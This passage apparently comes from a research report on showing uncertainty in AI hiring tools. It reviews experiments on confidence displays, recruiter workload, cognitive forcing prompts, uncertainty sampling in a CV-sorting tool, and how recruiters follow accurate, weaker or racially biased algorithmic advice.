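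The label is the simplest kind of *ordered category*, a scale with a few levels from low to high. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Zhao and others in which ordered displays of uncertainty did more to calibrate people's use of a model. Numbers and charts can be more precise, but Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread them. Words feel more natural, though people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. No experiment in the table compared all these formats on the same task with the same estimates, so the results do not show which formats work better.

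None of these experiments used a ranked list. Cresswell and colleagues even withheld the model's order of the answers in each set, to isolate the effect of the set itself. This is a large gap, because rankings differ from single recommendations in ways that could change the effect of showing uncertainty. Participants in the other experiments considered each piece of advice in turn, whereas a recruiter decides how far down the list to read, and an uncertainty mark beside the 70th name can't help her if she stops at the 50th. Each candidate's place also depends on everyone else's, so the uncertainty is about their relative order rather than whether one answer is right.

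Recruiters could easily misread a confidence percentage in a ranked list. Manatal already shows how well a candidate matches the job as a percentage. If the screen also showed "90%" as a measure of confidence, a recruiter might take it as the chance that Ana belongs on the shortlist, the reliability of her score, the share of the requirements she meets, or the chance that she would do the job well. Only the first two concern uncertainty in the ranking. A label such as "in the top 50 in 9 out of 10 runs of the software" would at least make clear what was counted, and it resembles the wording Zhang and colleagues used.

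Ordered categories might suit the decision better. The software could label candidates "clearly on the shortlist", "close to the cut-off" or "clearly below it", based on each candidate's probability of being in the top *k*. The recruiter would then know where reading another CV could change the outcome. However, the labels would bring back the sharp boundaries that critics disliked in score banding. It is also unknown whether recruiters would make better choices with them.

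### How typical are better decisions?

In these experiments, showing uncertainty changed people's behaviour more often than it improved their decisions. Only first-person hedges and conformal sets clearly improved accuracy. The experiments differ too much to estimate an average effect by counting their results, but it would be unwise to assume that a new display will improve decisions.

The size of a gain also depends on the comparison. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person hedges did much better than those who saw none, but no better than those who had no AI at all. Cresswell and colleagues mainly compared against fixed sets of three answers. In the income experiment, people with confidence scores did no better than the AI alone. Li, Yang and colleagues say that earlier studies often found the same, mainly because people followed wrong advice they could have corrected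 themselves. An employer deciding whether a display is worthwhile should compare it both with the ordinary ranking and with what recruiters could do without a ranking.

The two medical experiments had different results even though they used the same kind of question, similar measures and an AI that was right half the time. A few words of doubt improved accuracy in one, but a bar showing doubt about the whole answer did not in the other. People in the second experiment also agreed with the AI less often to begin with (67 per cent compared with 81 per cent), so there may have been less overreliance for a display to correct. Recruiters who already distrust their software might similarly gain less from a warning than those who follow it without question.

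### When the stated confidence is wrong

So far, the worked example has assumed that the software's marks are accurate. If the software is overconfident and marks 20 of the 40 unsure pairs as confident, the recruiter accepts its advice on those pairs and gets 13 right. She would have got 14 right by judging them herself, at her rate of 70 per cent, so her total falls from 82 to 81. If the software is underconfident and marks 20 of the confident pairs as unsure, she judges them herself and gets 14 right, whereas the software would have got 18. Her total falls from 82 to 78, and she has to read 20 more pairs of CVs.

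The harm from a wrong mark is the difference between the software's accuracy and the recruiter's on the pairs it affects. Overconfidence did little harm in this example because the two were almost equally accurate on those pairs. It would do more harm where the software is weakest. If the 20 pairs included people with unusual careers, such as the former nurse who taught herself SQL, and the software was right on only 8, following it would give the recruiter six fewer right answers than her own judgment would. Most of those mistakes would hurt unusual candidates, whom the display was supposed to help.

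Li, Yang and colleagues tested the effects of overconfidence and underconfidence in AI advice. In their first experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and chose which of three cities each one showed. They then saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score and could change their answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for everyone. Its average confidence was 70 per cent in the well-calibrated group, 80 per cent in the overconfident group and 60 per cent in the underconfident group.

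| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy | Noticed that the scores were too high or too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | n/a |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low cut the benefit of the advice by roughly two-fifths or more. The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong suggestions, and the underconfident one led them to reject more right ones. Most people in those two groups thought the scores were about right. They had no easy way to check, because they did not get feedback on each answer, which the second experiment later provided.

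In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate, and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. They responded by trusting the AI's suggestions less overall and rejecting more of the good ones, rather than by correcting the confidence scores, for example by reading 80 per cent as 70. Their results were not significantly better than those in the first experiment.

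Warren and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in ratings. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points out of five when people learned that an answer was right, and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. It fell particularly sharply when the chatbot had stated high confidence in a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, but the photograph experiment shows that too much caution also causes problems. In hiring, it would lead people to reject good recommendations and read CVs they could safely have skipped.

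A display based on masking could show too much or too little uncertainty, depending on how many features the developers hide. Li, Yang and colleagues could set the right level of confidence because they knew which city each picture showed. A hiring platform has no known correct ranking to compare against, so a recruiter who mistook a stable rank for a correct one would get no feedback revealing the mistake.

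## How much work does showing uncertainty add?

Even an accurate display of uncertainty takes effort to understand, and it may lead recruiters to read more applications. A clearer chart is easier to understand but doesn't reduce the extra reading. If the software marks 40 candidates who all deserve another look, the recruiter still has 40 CVs to reread.

### Measuring effort

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a widely used questionnaire on cognitive load. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. The ratings cover the whole task, so they can't show whether a recruiter struggled with the uncertainty display or with the CVs.

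*Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) lists psychologist John Sweller's three kinds of cognitive load, or mental effort. *Intrinsic load* comes from the task itself, such as comparing Ana's experience with Ben's. *Extraneous load* comes from how information is presented, such as in a confusing chart. *Germane load* is the effort of learning, such as working out when the ranking tends to fail. A display that adds extraneous load wastes the recruiter's time, but one that adds germane load may help her later.

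People may also report little effort because they made little. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), participants who saw several answers from a language model did not report a significantly higher load than those who saw one. The researchers thought that engaging with all the answers would have to increase the load, so they suspected that participants had not done so. The difference may also have been too small to detect. A recruiter who ignored every uncertainty mark would likewise report no extra effort, and a vendor could mistake her report for evidence that the display was easy to use.

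| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | People's own ratings after the task | Where the effort went, and whether people engaged at all |
| Time | How long people took | Whether they were thinking, reading or distracted |
| Second task | How much worse people do at another task at the same time | Which part of the main task took their attention |
| Eye tracking | Pupil size, blinks and where people look | Why they looked there, and whether it helped |
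| Reading load | The share of applications a recruiter must read to find a given share of the suitable candidates | How long and how difficult each application is |

*The role of explanation format and certainty expression* shows both the value and the limits of eye tracking. Whether a system expressed certainty affected people's pupil size, how often they blinked and how often their gaze settled on the relevant parts of the screen. People also followed uncertain advice less often, which the researchers attribute to higher cognitive load. But people should follow uncertain advice less often if it is less reliable, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they were overloaded.

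### Uncertainty under pressure

The specialists at the prototype's workshop said that recruiters have little time for each decision. A display that people understand in a quiet experiment might therefore fail in an office. Zhou, Arshad and colleagues tested what happens to people's trust while they are also occupied with another mental task, in *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (2017).

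In one study, 42 people, mostly researchers, planned budgets for inspecting water pipes. Each participant saw two curves, one for each predictive model, showing what share of pipe failures a city would find by inspecting a given length of pipe. A simulated assistant recommended a budget, which the participant could accept, change or ignore. In a third of the tasks, the curves were plain lines. In the rest, a band around each line showed the model's uncertainty, and the two bands overlapped in half of these tasks.

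Throughout each task, participants had to remember a random number of three, five, seven or nine digits, which was meant to impose load, not to measure it. Each person completed 36 tasks and rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 9 after each one.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty raised trust under low load and lowered it under high load. Their statistical tests support the drop under high load better than the rise under low load. When people had to remember nine digits, they trusted the assistant significantly less with separate bands than with plain lines. With overlapping bands, they also trusted it significantly less when remembering nine digits than when remembering three. When they had to remember three digits, they trusted it significantly more with overlapping bands than with separate ones, but the paper reports no significant rise over plain lines.

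Overlapping bands resemble a screen that marks Ana and Ben as too close to separate. Based on these results, a recruiter with time to think might accept such a mark, while a recruiter under pressure might trust the whole system less because of it. But remembering digits is not much like working through 242 applications, and the participants rated their trust without any feedback on whether the assistant was reliable. The experiment also doesn't show how much effort the bands themselves added, because participants rated their mental effort only as a check that remembering the digits was demanding.

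Lower trust may not change what busy people do. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* describes earlier research in which people under high load kept relying on a system even though they trusted it less.

### Numbers or traffic lights

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, used a ranked list, which makes their task more like a recruiter's. They asked 104 people, about half of them students, to answer customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI ranked eight prepared replies by how well they matched it. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light.

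The average NASA-TLX workload score was 27.3 out of 100 with numbers and 31.9 with traffic lights. The difference was not statistically significant, and by the usual margin-of-error calculation it could be anywhere from practically zero to almost ten points. Every list in the experiment showed uncertainty in some form, so the results can't establish how much work either format added.

Markus and colleagues had expected the traffic lights to be easier. They suggest that numbers may have felt easier because they always put one reply ahead, whereas two yellow lights leave people to choose for themselves. This also seems to have affected accuracy. In two of the ten emails, the right reply was second on the list:

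- When the top two replies scored 0.57 and 0.43, both had yellow lights. With the lights, 45 of 51 people chose correctly, compared with 35 of 53 with numbers.
- When the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, the first reply had a yellow light and the second a red one. Here 43 of 51 people chose correctly with the lights, compared with 51 of 53 with numbers.

Two emails are too few to separate the effect of the display from the difficulty of the questions, but the pattern makes sense. If Ana scores 81 and Ben scores 80, the scores make Ana look better. If both have the same colour, the recruiter has to compare them herself, which takes more effort but may give Ben a better chance. Different colours may put her off a candidate worth reading about.

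### Working through the software's steps

Some interfaces show how the software reached its answer and ask people to follow the same steps. A recruiter might judge Ben's SQL, healthcare experience and education separately before seeing his rank. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 233 people who checked factual claims against Wikipedia documents. The system used language models to divide each claim into three smaller facts, check each one and combine the results.

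All participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's answer. The first group then saw only the AI's verdict, and the second also saw its steps. The third group worked through the steps themselves before seeing the AI's version. The fourth did the same and also had to rate how useful each document was. The AI was right on seven claims out of ten. The middle columns of the table below show averages of the published figures for individual claims.

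| What people did | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Saw the verdict and its steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Worked through the steps first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Worked through the steps and rated the documents | 74% | 32% | 62% |

People who worked through the steps agreed with the AI 75 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those who saw only its verdict. He et al. interpret this as a sign of a more critical mindset. Working through the steps helped on two of the three claims the AI got wrong, but not on average, and it led people to reject more of the AI's right answers.

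Working through the steps did not significantly raise reported mental demand. Rating the documents did, and it also made people much more frustrated than those who saw only the verdict. The people who rated documents were also the least accurate group. The researchers had intended the ratings to make people look more carefully at the evidence. They suspect that the extra load cancelled out any benefit and that people who became less sure of themselves turned back to the AI.

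Among the people who worked through the steps, the half who judged the individual facts more accurately got 70 per cent of the claims right, and the other half got 58 per cent. This may mean that careful work on the steps improves accuracy, or only that some people were better at checking facts. He and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under 15 minutes, so recruiters who hurry through a list may use the steps less carefully than the people in these results.

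The system showed its reasoning but not its uncertainty, so the experiment applies to rank displays only by analogy. It suggests that a recruiter could look at a breakdown of Ben's score without feeling overloaded, but that grading every line of evidence would be too much.

### Questions before the answer

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt people before they accept a machine's advice. These began in medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In hiring, the software might make a recruiter choose between Ana and Ben before it shows her the ranking.

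Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs with 199 people. For each pictured meal, they chose the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate and picked a healthier replacement. An AI that was right 75 per cent of the time suggested answers. Some people saw the suggestion with an explanation, while others had to do something first, such as wait for it to appear, which gave them time to form their own view.

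| Measure | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I found this task difficult" (out of 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

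Forced thinking significantly reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Forced thinking didn't make the task feel harder, although people found the system more complex. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forced thinking lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain on the questions it got wrong.

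The extra thought would be more useful if it came only where people needed it. If the interruptions had appeared only when the AI was wrong, and had worked just as well, overall accuracy would have been about 61 per cent instead of 57. No system can detect exactly when it is wrong, so 61 per cent is an upper limit. A good uncertainty estimate could achieve some of this gain by limiting interruptions to doubtful cases, which would also make them less frequent.

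Forced thinking helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. On the strictest measure, choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Recruiters who don't enjoy demanding mental work might therefore gain little from a display that makes them stop and think.

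The wording of a prompt also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI set out a plan and then wrote a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would differ if a key step changed, and a third did both.

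The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Combining the two kinds of question seemed to add no benefit and may have done harm. Users thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so an employer that chose prompts by recruiters' preferences could choose the less effective kind. In hiring, a question about assumptions might be "Has the software assumed that Ben knows little SQL because he mentions it only once?" Such a question makes the recruiter think about the evidence without requiring her to reread his entire CV. However, nobody in the experiment was assessing a job applicant.

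### When uncertain CVs come first

The best figures on extra reading come from *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a tool that helps academic hiring committees decide which CVs to read first. On AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic vacancies, a committee uploads the job advert and the CVs, and the tool ranks the CVs. The committee can then read a few and label each one as relevant or not. After at least three labels of each kind, the tool trains a small model on them and reorders the CVs. It repeats this after every new label.

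The tool has a button that suggests which CV to label next. The button's first version used *uncertainty sampling*, a common machine learning method that picks the CV whose score is closest to the cutoff between relevant and irrelevant. In theory, labeling the hardest cases improves the model most. But the committee has to read each CV it labels, so the method also affects how the committee spends its time.

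To measure this, Mohammadi and colleagues had a language model write 300 CVs for a real vacancy in computer science, half of them for suitable candidates. They then simulated different ways of choosing which CVs to label, running each 20 times. They counted how many CVs a committee would read to find 95 per cent of the suitable candidates, including those it read to label them.

| How the committee chose 120 CVs to label | Suitable candidates among the 120 | Fewest CVs any ranking could require | Share of the pile the committee read | CVs read out of 300 |
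|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | n/a | 143 | 65.3% | 196 |
| At random | 60 | 203 | 69.1% | 207 |
| Highest and lowest scores in turn | 60 | 203 | 70.0% | 210 |
| Most uncertain first | 22 | 241 | 81.7% | 245 |

The difference arises because few of the most uncertain CVs come from suitable candidates. The pile has 150 suitable candidates, so the committee has to find 143 of them to reach 95 per cent. If it labels the 120 most uncertain CVs, it finds only 22. Even with a perfect ranking, finding the other 121 takes at least 121 more CVs, for a total of at least 241. If the 120 CVs are chosen at random instead, the committee finds 60 suitable candidates, which leaves 83 to find and a minimum total of 203.

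Both approaches came within about four CVs of their minimum, so both ranked the remaining CVs almost perfectly. Uncertainty sampling added more work because most of the CVs it picked were unsuitable, and the committee would otherwise have skipped many of them. It required reviewing 49 more CVs than using no labels at all. That adds about 25 minutes at 31 seconds per CV, or nearly two and a half hours at three minutes per CV, which may be more realistic for academic CVs.

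Labelling a few CVs can still save work. A committee that labels 24 CVs at random will find about 12 suitable candidates and could at best finish after reading 155 CVs. But when it labelled more than about 80, the committee read more CVs than if it had labelled none, even when it chose which CVs to label at random.

The extra reading had a benefit. Uncertainty sampling was the only method that never dropped a suitable candidate, whereas random labelling dropped 3 to 4 per cent of the suitable candidates in the test set. That would be about five people in a pile with 150 suitable candidates. An employer might accept more reading to avoid losing them, especially if they were the unusual candidates that software tends to undervalue.

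Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the button's method anyway. The button now suggests CVs from across the range of scores, with more from the middle than from either end, and the guidance for committees is to label a couple of dozen and stop. The researchers report no test of the new button with users.

The results come from simulations of a single vacancy, and nobody read any of the CVs. The language model wrote longer CVs for stronger candidates, which made the pile unusually easy to sort. The tool still came close to the best possible reading order with a second set of CVs that were all of similar length. The comparison between labelling methods depends mainly on which CVs the committee reads first, so the differences in length hardly affect it.

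The proportion of suitable candidates matters more. When the researchers reduced it to 10 per cent, a committee using an already trained model found 95 per cent of the suitable candidates after reading 16 per cent of the pile, which would be 48 CVs out of 300. If 48 CVs are enough, it makes no sense to read 120 to train the model, whichever ones the committee chooses.

The IBM prototype doesn't require the recruiter to train a model, and it picks uncertain candidates by rank entropy rather than closeness to a cut-off. The 81.7 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict how much she would read with the prototype. But any display that leads her to candidates who turn out to be unsuitable adds to her reading, because she still has to find the suitable ones elsewhere.

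### A time budget

In an invented example, a recruiter spends three minutes on each of 50 shortlisted profiles, or 150 minutes in total. This is much longer per profile than the first glance described earlier. If the software marks ten profiles as uncertain and she spends six minutes on each of those, the total rises by 20 per cent to 180 minutes (40 × 3 + 10 × 6).

| What the recruiter reads | Total time |
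|---|---|
| 50 profiles, no marks | 150 minutes |
| 50 profiles, 10 of them uncertain | 180 minutes |
| The same, plus 10 seconds to interpret the display for each of the 50 | 188 minutes |
| 50 profiles, plus 10 uncertain ones from outside the shortlist | 210 minutes |
| 50 profiles, 40 of them uncertain | 270 minutes |

In this example, interpreting the display adds eight minutes and the extra reading adds 30 to 120. A clearer design could save a few of the eight minutes, but the number of marks affects the total far more. Nair and colleagues found that most candidates' ranks overlapped too much to tell the candidates apart, so a display that marked every overlap could easily lead to the workload in the last row of the table.

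The recruiter could get back to 150 minutes by spending 45 seconds less on each of the 40 profiles without marks. This is reasonable if the software ranks those profiles reliably. But if some are unmarked only because it scores every version of a candidate's CV too low, as it might with the former nurse, she will be spending less time on the people she most needs to check and will overlook them.

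If the recruiter has only 150 minutes and reads the uncertain profiles first, they take an hour, which leaves time for 30 of the other 40. The uncertainty marks would shift her attention away from the ten candidates she doesn't reach, but her total time would not change. Time or NASA-TLX scores alone might not reveal this, so a study should also record which profiles she opens.

### Keeping the cost down

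Many interfaces offer *details on demand*, showing a simple sign first and a full explanation only when someone clicks on it. If the recruiter opens the explanation for only the ten uncertain candidates, at ten seconds each, interpreting the display takes her less than two minutes instead of eight. The saving depends on her knowing when to click. The results of Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy difficult thinking would benefit more from this feature, while others might never open the explanation.

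An explanation also takes less effort if it fits the way people already work. In *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)*, Krishnan and Hofmann (2021) propose such a design for forensic examiners, who compare the marks on two bullets under a microscope to decide whether they came from the same gun. The software's steps match that visual comparison, so that examiners can check its results without advanced statistics. Similarly, a recruiter could be given a link to the line in Ben's CV that his place depends on. If checking each of the ten uncertain profiles then took one extra minute instead of three, the total would be 160 minutes instead of 180. The risk, as with the diagram in the medical experiment, is that she checks less.

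The academic CV sorter also prompts reviewers to recheck a CV when their label differs sharply from its score. This adds work only in those cases, and the recheck should be quick because the reviewer has just read the CV. The prompt can't help candidates whose CVs the reviewer never opened.

Among those candidates, the software could mark only the ones close to the edge of the shortlist, for example those with a 25 to 75 per cent chance of making the top 50. Dan, who is certain of a place, would no longer have a mark.

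Marking only candidates near the cut-off doesn't guarantee a small number of marks. In a pool of 1,000 with heavily overlapping ranks, hundreds of people could be near the cut-off, and the CV sorter's suggestions added a lot of work even though they came from close to a cut-off. Limiting the number of marks would make the extra time predictable. With a limit of ten and six minutes for each marked profile, it would range from 30 minutes, if all ten were already on the shortlist, to an hour, if none were. But the limit would also leave the 11th candidate unmarked, even if her chance of a place was almost the same as the 10th's.

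## How do recruiters use AI advice and explanations in experiments?

The extra minutes that an uncertainty display takes are worthwhile only if recruiters can tell when to overrule the software. Several researchers have studied how people, in some cases professional recruiters, screen CVs with advice from an algorithm. None of them told participants how certain a candidate's rank was, but they varied the advice's accuracy, bias and accompanying explanation, and recruiters would have to deal with all three when reading an uncertainty display.

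### A better tool and a worse one

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, hired at their usual rates through an online freelancing platform. The paper is undated, but its web address suggests it was uploaded in July 2022. In December 2024, Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) still called it an unpublished working paper.

Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to invite each applicant to an interview. The instructions told them to consider only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer, unlike in real hiring. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

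One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or always. All recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with their assigned tool, if they had one, and were told whether each decision was right. The results come from the last 32 applications, for which recruiters received no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

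| Tool | Advice followed | Time per CV | Right decisions | Score including confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

(The figures for the groups with a tool add the paper's estimated effects to the average of the group without one. Collins worked out the percentages of right decisions for the two imperfect tools in the same way.)

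The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 60 per cent longer on each CV than those with the better one. They seem mainly to have spent longer on the sections of the application they opened, since they did not open significantly more of them.

It is much less certain that the extra time helped. The two groups' shares of right decisions differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that recruiters did better with the weaker tool depends on the last column, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. A decision made with extreme confidence scores 1 if it is wrong and 10 if it is right. The difference on this measure is borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the control variables).

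Recruiters with the better tool made more mistakes by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, although the title suggests that they stopped paying attention and accepted bad advice. Since every decision was a yes or a no, the averages show roughly how they treated each kind of advice. They followed about 74 of every 100 recommendations and made about 74 right decisions. For both to be true, they must have followed about 67 of the 85 right recommendations and 7 of the 15 wrong ones. They therefore rejected about 18 right recommendations and accepted only 7 wrong ones, so by the definitions used here, underreliance caused more than twice as many mistakes as overreliance. Recruiters with the perfect tool overruled it about 15 per cent of the time, although they had been told it was right in more than 99 per cent of cases.

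By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the weaker tool would have followed about 52 of the 75 right recommendations and only 1 of the 25 wrong ones. It would be surprising if they caught nearly all of the tool's mistakes, because recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time. Perhaps the mistakes were easy to spot, or perhaps the 53 per cent does not measure what it appears to. Either way, the 53 per cent is weak evidence that these recruiters were better at judging when to follow the advice.

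Collins concludes more bluntly that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. A recruiter who had followed every recommendation from the better tool would have been right 85 per cent of the time instead of 74. That argument works for maths scores in a database, but an employer choosing real candidates has no comparable figure for its own tool, so it would not know what it would lose by removing the recruiter.

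The weaker tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience, and by 0.4 points among the others. The perfect tool helped the experienced group less, raising their accuracy by 10.9 points compared with 16.8 for the others. Dell'Acqua thinks experienced recruiters are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the tool is often wrong but lowers their accuracy when it is always right. The paper reports no test of the difference between the two groups, so this pattern may be due to chance.

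### When is a candidate worth checking?

Dell'Acqua expected the weaker tool to do better because of a mathematical model. In it, the recruiter uses the tool's signal to work out *P*, the probability that a candidate is good. She can accept the more likely answer, or she can check the candidate herself at a cost *C*, measured as a share of the value of a right decision. She checks when

*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

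Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the tool leaves the recruiter 85 per cent sure about every candidate, she checks them all and makes no mistakes, given the model's assumption that checking always reveals the truth. If a better tool leaves her 92 per cent sure about every candidate, checking is no longer worthwhile, so she checks none of them and makes eight mistakes in every 100 decisions. The employer ends up with worse decisions under the better tool, although the recruiter has behaved sensibly.

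The assumption about checking is the weak point. Dell'Acqua made it for simplicity and argues that the same tension would remain if effort merely improved accuracy. In the experiment, however, recruiters working alone were right less often than either imperfect tool, so more checking could easily lead them to make more mistakes.

The model also assumes that the recruiter knows *P* for each candidate, which is close to what an uncertainty display would show her. Recruiters learned from the published instructions how accurate the tool was overall and that its mistakes had occurred on close calls, but not whether a particular CV was a close call.

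### Stated quality and actual quality

Each group's instructions described its own tool. The table shows how the descriptions differed.

| What the instructions covered | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance so far | "well" | "very well" | "extremely well" |
| The firm's view of the candidates selected | "pleased" | "very pleased" | "very pleased" |
| Mistakes on close calls | "some" | "a few" | Not mentioned |
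| Right recommendations | "large majority", about 75% | "vast majority", about 85% | "almost always", more than 99% |

Recruiters with the weaker tool therefore received worse advice and a less flattering description of the tool. Either could have made them spend longer on each CV, and the experiment can't separate the two. Recruiters would have learned little about their tool's accuracy from the eight practice applications. With eight recommendations, the better tool would make at most one mistake about 66 per cent of the time, and the weaker one about 37 per cent, so many recruiters would have seen similar results whichever tool they had. For that reason, the description probably mattered, but recruiters may also have noticed advice that conflicted with the CV.

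Collins points out that the tool's description changed in several ways at once. He suspects that people react little to the difference between 75 and 85 per cent and that phrases such as "very pleased" may have had more effect, though he says this is a guess. If a more guarded description keeps recruiters alert, a firm could describe the better tool in the weaker tool's wording and still benefit from its higher accuracy. Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear if the experiment is repeated, but is more optimistic that the difference in time would remain.

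To separate the effect of a tool's quality from the effect of its description, an experimenter would need to give some recruiters the better tool with the weaker tool's description, and others the weaker tool with the better tool's description. Dell'Acqua's experiment had no group that used a tool without being told its accuracy, so the results don't show whether disclosing accuracy is better than saying nothing. That comparison matters for the EU AI Act, which requires the vendor to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

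### Equal candidates and biased advice

Advice can also decide the outcome when nothing else separates the candidates. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Participants did not have to be recruiters, and when asked how much experience they had of hiring or managing employees, their most common answer was "a small amount".

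In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, and the researchers had chosen work histories of similar quality for them. Two of the four were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations indicated race. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

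Each participant did one round without advice, then three with simulated AI recommendations in random order. One set of recommendations was balanced, and the other two favoured White or non-White candidates to different degrees. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. Because participants had to choose three people, they nearly always chose more from one group than the other. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates for eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager, and eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

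| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49.3% | n/a | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Mostly White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Mostly non-White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
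| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it recommended candidates from only one group, participants deviated a little but still followed it about 85 to 91 per cent of the time. They followed it whether it favoured or disadvantaged White candidates.

The participants were not necessarily choosing worse people, since the qualified candidates were about equally good. Each decision was like choosing between Ana and Ben when their scores are one point apart, and a recruiter might reasonably let the software break such a tie. But if every recruiter lets the same biased software break every tie, the shortlists as a whole will be heavily skewed.

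An uncertainty display could help here by showing participants that the four candidates were too close to separate. They might then have chosen evenly, as they did without advice. But if a model consistently scores candidates of one race higher, their ranks would stay steady, so a display based on masking or repeated scoring could show the biased order as certain. Wilson and colleagues tested neither possibility.

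Some participants took an implicit association test before they read the CVs. In this test, people sort words and pictures quickly, and their speed shows how strongly they associate, for example, a race with high status. After the test, participants seemed about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about status. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was. The test does not seem to have changed how closely people followed the AI. Some employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias, but these results are weak support for a whole training course.

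There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Wilson and colleagues discarded 15 per cent of the rounds because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate, and others because of an error in the recommendations. Even in the remaining rounds, participants may have been less careful than people who screen CVs for a living. In an exploratory analysis, though, hiring experience made no noticeable difference to how people chose.

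### Wrong advice in front of professionals

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) found that professionals can follow wrong advice too. The study involved 694 people who screened applications as part of their work. Each read a job offer and assessed two invented CVs, one suitable and one not. Some received no recommendation, and others received one from an algorithm or a human expert. The recommendation favoured either the suitable candidate or the unsuitable one.

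The participants trusted the human expert more than the algorithm. Yet when the algorithm's recommendation was inconsistent, they favoured the unsuitable CV over the suitable one. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had instead predicted that an inconsistent human recommendation would have more influence than an inconsistent algorithmic one, citing earlier research in which people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

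One possible explanation is that people have to notice a mistake before it can lower their trust. Participants who read the recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it and never form their own view of the CVs. With only two CVs, the experiment also gave people little chance to learn that the algorithm was unreliable. A recruiter who uses the same software for months might become warier if she noticed its mistakes.

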